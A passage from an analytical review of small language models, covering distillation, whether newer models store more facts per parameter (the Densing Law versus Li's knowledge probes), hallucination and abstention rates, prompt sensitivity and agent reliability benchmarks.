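| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 13 billion parameters | 86.3% → 87.7% | 73.8% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 billion | 93.5% → 93.8% | 79.2% → 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 billion | 92.3% → 92.5% | 76.0% → 77.6% |

Every score improved, though the gains on the longer summaries were small compared with the variation between training settings. The comparison is cleanest for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, because the Llama-2 student also trained on text its teacher had written. Results were less favorable on a second measure, which detects hallucinations from how the model divides its attention between the article and its own text. At the strongest setting, this score improved in three of the six cases and got worse in the other three.

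Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary training text gives only one continuation of "The student did well in", such as "physics", so training on it treats "maths" as wrong. A teacher gives both words some probability, which makes the student less likely to become overconfident. In summarization, the source text also contains every fact the student needs, so copying the teacher's tendency to answer does little harm. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the results on unknown facts, but it doesn't test whether a teacher's probabilities would reduce false answers from memory.

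### Whether robustness transfers

Distillation trains a student model to match its teacher only on the training inputs, and only in the outputs being compared. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that a student can therefore keep the teacher's test score but lose its robustness, calibration or ability to abstain.

A student model should inherit robustness best when its teacher is robust and the training prompts include the kinds of changes users will introduce. Suppose a teacher answers "Canberra" to three wordings of the question about Australia's capital. If the student trains on only one wording, its training does nothing to keep its answers to the other two the same. If it trains on all three, it has a better chance of inheriting the teacher's consistency, but if the teacher answers "Sydney" to one of them, the student learns that error too.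 The same reasoning applies to misspellings and irrelevant clauses.

Wang mainly reviews evidence from cases where these conditions don't hold. In research on distilled code models, students kept most of their accuracy on standard tests, but under adversarial attack (inputs altered to cause errors) their performance dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers' did. In the worst case, a student would lose 38.5 points if its teacher lost 10, though this result comes only from code models. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, gains on familiar data didn't reliably carry over to unfamiliar data.

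A teacher can also pass on specific weaknesses. Mason-Williams and colleagues planted an error in the training text of a very small language model, and students distilled from that model learned the error.

Training a student on text it generates itself can expose it to one kind of altered input, text containing the mistakes it will later have to continue from. A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice recovering from these mistakes, so errors could compound in long answers.

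Confidence also depends on the questions used in training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B on software tool use and tested it on chemistry questions. Its ECE was 0.599 after standard distillation and 0.358 when the training target was its own success rate, so even with the better method, its confidence was still far from its accuracy on a subject it hadn't practiced.

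## Whether newer models store more facts per parameter

Developers have improved small models in several ways, including distillation. If small models know few rare facts because they were poorly trained, a small model from 2026 should know more of them than one of the same size from 2023. If they know few because they have few parameters, the two models should know about the same number.

### The Densing Law

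Small models have improved very quickly on general tests. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the improvement with a ratio they call capability density:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N(S)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the model's actual number of parameters, and $\hat N(S)$ is the number a reference model would need to reach the same test score $S$. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

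The researchers trained only small reference models, in six sizes from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve relating size to how well a model predicts the text of correct answers. A second curve, fitted with the help of larger existing models, relates those predictions to test scores. Together the two curves give the size a reference model would need to reach a given score, assuming it trains on a trillion tokens.

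Xiao and colleagues used five tests of general knowledge, logic, math and programming to calculate the density of 29 open base models. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density at each date doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they named the Densing Law. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University. At that rate, density grows about 116-fold in two years.

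Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better training text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and because the reference model is always trained on one trillion, longer training counts as higher density. Most models that developers made by distilling larger ones or cutting out parts of them had a lower density than the originals.

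### Why facts might not compress

A model can replace many memorized cases with one rule. It could memorize the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but learning to add digits and carry takes far fewer parameters. Better training can therefore fit the same skill into a smaller model. No rule gives the year a town was founded, so a model has to store each year separately.

Li concludes that the Densing Law should hold for skills but not for facts. The argument implies a limit on how many facts a model can hold, such as the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, but it doesn't show that models have reached that limit. Released models probably store far fewer facts than they could, so better training could raise the number of facts per parameter for a while. Storing skills in fewer parameters would also leave more room for facts.

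The number of facts stored per parameter couldn't grow at the Densing Law's rate for long, though. At that rate, models that started at only 0.1 bits of fact per parameter would reach 2 bits after 4.3 doublings, or about 15 months.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's test, the Incompressible Knowledge Probes, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li sorted them with six "landmark" models of increasing ability. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark answers it correctly and the next weaker landmark doesn't:

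| Tier | Landmark | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen3-32B | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen3-235B | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
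| 7 | None | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

GPT-5 generated 401 of the questions, nearly all for the easier tiers, because a model can't generate questions about facts it hasn't stored. Another 557 come from Wikidata, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from earlier versions of the test.

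Li discarded questions whose answers a model could work out, and questions that a weaker landmark model answered correctly but a stronger one didn't, which made up about 15% of the candidates. Questions in the second group often had ambiguous wording or more than one defensible answer. A later check for people and places that share a name removed 89 more questions, leaving 1,311.

A right answer earns one point, and the right research field without any supporting detail earns half a point. Wrong answers and refusals both earn nothing. A model's score $A$ is the average of its seven tier scores. Across 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the best fit is

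$$A = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

where $N$ is in billions of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, so the formula predicts 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 54% for one with 70 billion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2$ = 0.910).

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explains 67% of the variation in scores, and the active number explains only 41%. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), which reanalyzed the first version of the study, suggests that this gap may overstate the advantage of the total count. Most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. In the reanalysis, estimating each count from a model's score gave a typical error of a factor of 1.69 for active parameters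 and 1.49 for total parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models also score 2 to 4 points higher than dense models with the same total number of parameters. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, mixture-of-experts models stored about a quarter less knowledge per parameter than dense ones, so the advantage in released models probably comes from better data or longer training.

### The trend over time

To find out whether newer models know more than their size predicts, Li added the release date to the formula:

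$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2\, t$$

Here $t$ is the release date in months, so $\beta_2$ is the expected difference in score between two equally large models released a month apart. For 100 open models released from September 2023 to June 2026, Li estimates $\beta_2$ at +0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033.

The Densing Law would predict a much larger figure. If density doubles every 3.5 months, a model of fixed size should gain as much in that time as it would from twice as many parameters. With $\beta_1$ at 0.149, doubling the parameters adds about 4.5 points, which works out at +0.0129 a month. Over two years, the rates add up to very different gains:

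| | Change per month | Change over two years | Equivalent increase in parameters | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower end of the interval | −0.0004 | −1 point | 0.9 times | None |
| Li's estimate | +0.0013 | +3 points | 1.6 times | 35 months |
| Upper end of the interval | +0.0033 | +8 points | 3.4 times | 14 months |
| Densing Law | +0.0129 | +31 points | 116 times | 3.5 months |

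At Li's estimated rate, the typical score of a 7-billion-parameter model would rise from 38% to about 41% in two years. At the Densing rate, it would reach 69%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

The trend in facts per parameter is indistinguishable from zero, as Li says. The data clearly rule out the Densing rate, but they are consistent with a doubling every 14 months, which would be a substantial improvement. They therefore don't establish Li's conclusion that small recent models know no more than older ones of the same size.

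Li ran the same analysis on scores that developers had published for other tests. At a fixed size, scores rose by 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 0.6 on MMLU, but by only 0.03 on SimpleQA. This supports the distinction between skills and facts. But the SimpleQA figure comes from just ten models, and developers mostly publish SimpleQA scores for their larger models, so the figure is weak evidence about small ones.

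Comparisons within a family give mixed results. When every tier counts equally, Gemma 2 27B scores 42.8%, Gemma 3 27B scores 46.5% and Gemma 4 31B scores 47.0%. When every question counts equally, all three score between 48% and 49%, so there is hardly any sign of progress over three generations.

DeepSeek's models are the clearest exception. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and scores 74.8%, compared with 68.8% for the older V3, which is more than twice its size. By Li's formula, V4 Flash scores like a typical model with 1.5 trillion parameters. But a few older models also do far better than their size predicts. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, from 2024, scores like a model with about 490 billion parameters. The later Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scores like a model with 18 billion, possibly because it refuses so many questions.

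### Problems with the test

Li is the study's only author, and its first version had serious flaws. Sturb and LawrenceC found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. That version also deducted points for wrong answers, and the code reset negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without review. The latest version removes the deduction and many of the ambiguous questions.

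The nearly flat trend held up much better than the size estimates. It was −0.0010 a month in the first version. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each developer or model family, without reasoning variants, without the open landmark models, and with and without the reset to zero. The trend stayed within 0.004 of zero every time. That is far below the Densing rate, although 0.004 a month would add up to nearly 10 points in two years.

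Li's formula is also imprecise for individual models. A size inferred from a model's score can be off by a factor of up to about three in either direction, and one time in ten the error is larger. This makes a comparison of two models unreliable, but the errors partly cancel out in a trend across 100 models. However, many of the 100 are closely related, and some are the same model with and without reasoning, so the interval probably understates the true uncertainty.

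The way Li selected the questions favors larger models. Li discarded questions on which a stronger landmark model did worse than a weaker one, which made scores more likely to rise with size, so the $R^2$ of 0.910 probably overstates how well size predicts knowledge. Leaving the landmark models out of the fit doesn't solve this, because their results still affected which questions were kept.

The relationship doesn't depend entirely on this selection, though. *Predictable Confabulations*, which used no landmarks, asked 16 dense models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Model size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in the accuracy of the references. The selection also probably didn't hide progress over time. The stronger landmarks come from newer generations, so the selection removed some facts that older models knew and newer ones didn't,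 which should, if anything, make newer models look better.

Refusals are a bigger concern because they can hide knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%, so Claude Sonnet 4 probably still knew many of the facts it declined to state. The time analysis excludes Claude because it includes only open models, but a smaller increase in refusals among those models could still hide a real gain in knowledge.

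Deducting points for wrong answers reduces this problem, because a refusal then scores better than a wrong guess. Scores in the first version included this deduction and still showed no upward trend, which is some evidence against a large hidden gain. It is unclear whether the latest time analysis includes a deduction. According to the paper it does not, but the score in the trend formula is labelled "pen_acc", apparently short for penalized accuracy.

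Without a deduction for wrong answers, lucky guesses also raise a model's score. The 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 scored 17% on tier 5, slightly more than the 27-billion-parameter version. The smaller model presumably collected half points by naming plausible research fields. If newer small models guess less, they lose these points even when they know just as much as older ones.

A model may also have stored a fact that it can't recall when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its test but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, this fell to 11% or 12%. Newer models could therefore store more per parameter than Li's scores suggest. Size still had a large effect on storage. The share of facts that Gemma 3 hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

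### Whether the Densing prediction applies to facts

Li presents the result as falsifying the Densing Law, but Xiao and colleagues never claimed that the law held for obscure facts. Only one of their five tests, MMLU, is mainly about knowledge, and they say the growth rate depends on the tests used. Sturb and LawrenceC make the same objection. They also doubt the law itself, partly because Xiao and colleagues measured density against a family of very small models they had trained themselves.

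Another difference is that the Densing Law describes the best model at each date, while Li's coefficient describes the average open model. If only a few developers had learned to store many more facts per parameter, the best models would improve quickly and the average slowly. DeepSeek V4 Flash could be an early case of this. A closer comparison would track only the highest-scoring models for their size. Xiao and colleagues also left out instruct models, whereas Li's test includes many, and post-training can change how often a model refuses to answer.

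Li's result is more useful as evidence against a common inference from the Densing Law, that a new small model that matches an old large one on reasoning tests also knows as many facts. Newer models can know more overall. *Beyond Questions* (2026) had nine OpenAI models state facts about 200 subjects, and a combined score for correctness and completeness rose from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.51 for GPT-5.5, although not with every release. But OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so the newer ones may know more only because they have more parameters.

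The slow progress at a fixed size doesn't prove that models have run out of room for facts, either, because developers may not have tried to add more. One commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that training on the rarest facts would be as worthwhile as training on synthetic data and practice at solving problems. Since models store more when they see each fact more often, a developer could probably get a small model to store more rare facts by repeating them in training. But it would have to choose which facts to repeat, and either train for longer or use less text of other kinds.

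## Whether newer small models are more reliable

A small model from 2026 may not hold many more facts than one of the same size from 2023, since Li estimates that the number of facts stored at a given size has barely changed over time. The newer model could still be more reliable if its developers trained it to guess less or to give the same answer when a question is reworded. Large models have changed too, so a more reliable small model has not necessarily caught up with them.

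### Improvement and a narrowing gap

Let $e_S(t)$ be the error rate of a small model of some fixed size released at date $t$, and $e_L(t)$ the error rate of a large model from the same date. Small models have improved if $e_S$ has fallen. The gap is

$$G(t) = e_S(t) - e_L(t)$$

and it narrows only if the small model's error rate falls by more percentage points than the large model's. In each of these invented cases, the small model has an error rate of 60% in 2024 and the large one 40%:

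| Small model in 2026 | Large model in 2026 | Gap in points, 2024 → 2026 | Small model's error rate divided by the large model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 10% | 20 → 30 | 1.5 → 4 |
| 30% | 15% | 20 → 15 | 1.5 → 2 |
| 30% | 25% | 20 → 5 | 1.5 → 1.2 |

The small model improves a lot in every row, but in the top row its gap with the large model grows by half. The new small model in that row makes four times as many errors as the current large model, although it matches the old large one. In the middle row, the gap narrows in points but not as a ratio. The gap in points is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to save money with a small model, because it is the number of extra errors per hundred questions.

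Easy tests can make small models seem to be catching up with large ones. If a large model already gets 98% of the questions right, it can gain at most 2 points, so almost any progress by the small model narrows the gap. The gap may be wider on harder questions.

Changes to a test can also create false trends. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) vs. Qwen3.5 27B (Reasoning)* lists an estimated score of 23 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on version 4.3.2 of the company's general Intelligence Index. Its *Qwen3.8 27B* lists a score of 20 for a later model of the same size on version 5.0.2. The two versions combine different tests, so the lower score doesn't mean that the newer model is worse.

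### Knowing more or abstaining more

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall that penalizes false answers, gives some evidence about small models in one size class. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from February 2026 with about 35 billion parameters, had a net score of −48 on the original version of the test. The dense Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better, at −44.

The next model with the same design is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Doubleword, which sells access to the model, lists Artificial Analysis' results for it on its page *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* as 19% accuracy and 50% "non-hallucination", which implies a hallucination rate of 50%. These figures probably come from the original version too, because Doubleword lists them beside tests from an older edition of the Intelligence Index. They imply a net score of 19 − 0.50 × 81, or about −22, about 26 points higher than the older model's.

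This gain almost certainly came from guessing less. The older model's wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by 48 points, so it answered at most 26% of the questions correctly. If it also got 19% right, it got 67% wrong, which is a hallucination rate of 83%. For its rate to be as low as 50%, its accuracy would have to be only about 1%. With a rate of 83%, the newer model would have needed an accuracy of about 33% to reach the net score it did.

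Doubleword instead describes the 50% as the share of confident answers that were correct. If that is right, the model gave only about as many wrong answers as right ones, and the improvement was even larger.

Alibaba's large models changed as well. In this table, the figures for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models come from Artificial Analysis (2026). Those for the Max models, whose sizes Alibaba hasn't published, come from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded accuracies and rates.

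| Large model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 90% | 70% | −48 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 30% | 88% | 62% | −32 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | about 31% | 23% | about 16% | about 15 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | about 31% | 40% | about 28% | about 3 |

Within the Qwen3.5 generation, the large model led Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 16 points. Qwen3.7 Max leads Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by about 37 points, and Qwen3.8 Max leads it by about 25. The small model improved a great deal, but the gap grew. However, the Max models are from later generations than Qwen3.6, and a small model from the same generation as either one might trail it by less.

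The large models improved for different reasons at different times. From Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, nearly all of the gain came from higher accuracy, perhaps because the newer model has about 70% more parameters. From Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.7 Max, accuracy hardly changed, but the hallucination rate fell by 65 points. Qwen3.8 Max lost part of this improvement, so a newer model can guess more than its predecessor.

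### Small commercial models

For OpenAI's mini models, the answer depends on the measure. In Robertson and colleagues' test, the share of subjects described wrongly fell from 22% for GPT-4.1-mini to 4% for GPT-5-mini, so the small model overtook the large one. But the newer mini model also recognized fewer subjects, and its gap with the large model grew from 11 points to 37. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements would prefer the newer mini model, while someone who can check the answers might prefer the older one. The comparison covers only two generations from one developer, and the two mini models may differ in size.

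Some very small models now abstain on almost every question. In one edition of the results for the original AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, with the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12%. A model with a 1% hallucination rate that answered 5% of the questions correctly would answer only about 1% incorrectly. It would attempt about 6%, not counting any partly correct answers, while every model in the original November 2025 study attempted at least 42%.

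Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like this, with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, may still suit systems where it can look things up with external tools, because it can pass on the questions it can't answer. But they point out that searching well takes some knowledge. For example, a model that doesn't recognize an acronym in a question may search for the wrong thing.

A newer small model isn't always more reliable than an older one from another developer. Claude 4.5 Haiku, tested in the November 2025 study, had a hallucination rate of 26% and a net score of about −6. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from about April 2026, did worse on both measures, although it answered slightly more questions correctly.

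The best large models also became much more accurate over those months. The highest accuracy on the original test was 39% in the November study, and Artificial Analysis later recorded 57% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The gap in accuracy was 23 points between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and 38 points between GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each pair compares models from different developers, so these gaps give only a rough idea of the trend.

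Google's cheaper models seem to be an exception. Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 3 Flash at 54% and Gemini 3 Pro at 56%. But Google hasn't published the size of either model, and Flash could be a large mixture-of-experts model.

A small model can also improve at using documents it is given. In Roig's tests, the later version of Qwen3-4B fabricated less than the original and found more of the facts in the documents. Abstaining more often can't explain the higher accuracy, so the newer training probably also improved the model's ability to find facts in documents.

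### Prompt sensitivity in three generations

The interaction study by Qin and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen instruct models at similar sizes, which makes it possible to follow prompt sensitivity over time (lower scores are steadier):

| Parameters | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.6 billion | 1.669 | 1.684 | 1.668 |
| 1.5 to 1.7 billion | 1.477 | 1.676 | 1.639 |
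| 7 to 8 billion | 1.368 | 1.565 | 1.499 |
| 14 billion | Not tested | 1.454 | 1.425 |
| 32 billion | Not tested | 1.430 | 1.406 |
| 72 billion | 1.304 | 1.268 | Not tested |

Small models have not improved steadily across Qwen generations. From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters became clearly more sensitive, while the 72-billion-parameter model became slightly less sensitive. The gap between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models grew from 0.06 to 0.30. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, every size in the table became slightly less sensitive. The gap between the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and those with 32 billion narrowed from 0.14 to 0.09, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was still more sensitive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.

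The Qwen2.5 models are presumably more accurate than the Qwen2 models, so a drop in accuracy doesn't explain why the small ones became more sensitive. A change in post-training could be the cause, but the scores don't show which change. The scores also cover only one model family, and they measure changes inside the model rather than changes in its answers.

### Agents over two years

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Five are cheaper models that the researchers label "efficient": GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

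The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, running code and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer who might want to change a flight or get a refund. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

They ran every task five times to see whether the agent succeeded consistently. If it succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of the runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

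$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The researchers then average the scores over all tasks.

To measure prompt robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times the way people really type, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences. One version of a question about the population of Paris ends with "latest census pls". The score is the accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by the accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. It reflects both prompt sensitivity and one kind of distribution shift, since the rewritten tasks keep their meaning but look less like the originals. The researchers also changed data formats and made tools fail at random. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

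Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, including the newest. Sensitivity to rewritten tasks still varied widely, though it improved modestly in the latest flagship models. Most models handled changed formats and failing tools well, so these parts of the test can reveal little progress or difference between models.

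Calibration improved more than most other measures, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. But even the newest models were badly overconfident on τ-bench, though recent Claude models improved modestly. On τ-bench, but not on GAIA, newer models were generally better at giving successful attempts higher confidence than failed ones.

The calibration result depends partly on the quality of the test. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, almost all the agents appeared better calibrated. An agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

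### Small models in the agent study

Rabanser and colleagues also found that calibration and robustness generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

Another explanation is that weak agents fail consistently. Suppose a small model fails 80 of 100 tasks every time and succeeds in two or three of the five runs on each of the other 20. Its outcome consistency is 0.81, although it solves no task every time. A large model that solves 60 tasks every time and has similarly mixed results on the other 40 scores 0.62. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on harder tasks. The settings may also have favored the small models. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could,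 which removes most of the randomness, but the reasoning models ran with their default settings.

Lower accuracy also makes small models look less robust. If rewording lowers every model's accuracy by 5 points, a model that falls from 20% to 15% has a robustness of 0.75, and one that falls from 80% to 75% has a robustness of 0.94.

The comparison also mixes size with age. The median release date is October 2024 for the five cheaper models and around the end of November 2025 for the other ten. Calibration improved over time, so some of the larger models' advantage in it probably comes from being more than a year newer.

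For the same reason, the study doesn't establish whether the gap has narrowed. That would require a cheaper model and a flagship from each developer at each date, but only one of the five cheaper models came out after April 2025. The uncertainty is also large, especially on τ-bench, where an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of almost 20 points because there are only 26 tasks.

On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was among the best at identifying which tasks it had solved, along with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had confidence that distinguished solved tasks from failed ones better than chance. So a cheap model can match a flagship on one set of tasks, but the result may not carry over to another.

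*ConfidenceBench* gives a better comparison by date. The larger model had the better Brier score in every generation, which suggests that small models haven't caught up in this respect, although some of the difference may come from accuracy.

### What could produce these trends

Training a model to abstain should lower its hallucination rate while its accuracy stays level or falls slightly. On SimpleQA, the change from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini fits this pattern closely. Developers can train models of any size this way, so a small model can match a large one's rate of false answers even if it still knows less. They can also undo the improvement, perhaps by accident, when they train a new version for something else.

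Training on better text, or for longer, should raise accuracy. A small model can benefit while it has unused capacity, but a large model has more room for the additional facts. If both train on the same improved text, the gap in factual accuracy could well grow.

Reasoning before answering can improve a small model. Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8 27B a general index score of 10 without reasoning and 20 at its highest reasoning effort. At that setting it takes 28.8 minutes per task, against a median of 15.6 for similar models, and it costs more than most open models of its size. Some of the progress in small models therefore comes from extra computation, which reduces their main advantage of being fast and cheap to run. Large models can reason for longer too, so reasoning doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between small and large models. In the agent study, reasoning models were generally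 more reliable, but they weren't significantly better at predicting their own success on GAIA or more consistent on τ-bench.

Developers may also tune models to a particular test. A small model trained to respond strongly to AA-Omniscience's warning against guessing might still guess when a user asks a question without that warning. Running the same questions with and without the warning would show whether this happens.

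Published benchmarks can also exaggerate how far a new small model has caught up with an old large one. For example, Phi-2 matched Llama-2-70B on the published GSM8k problems but fell behind it on new ones.
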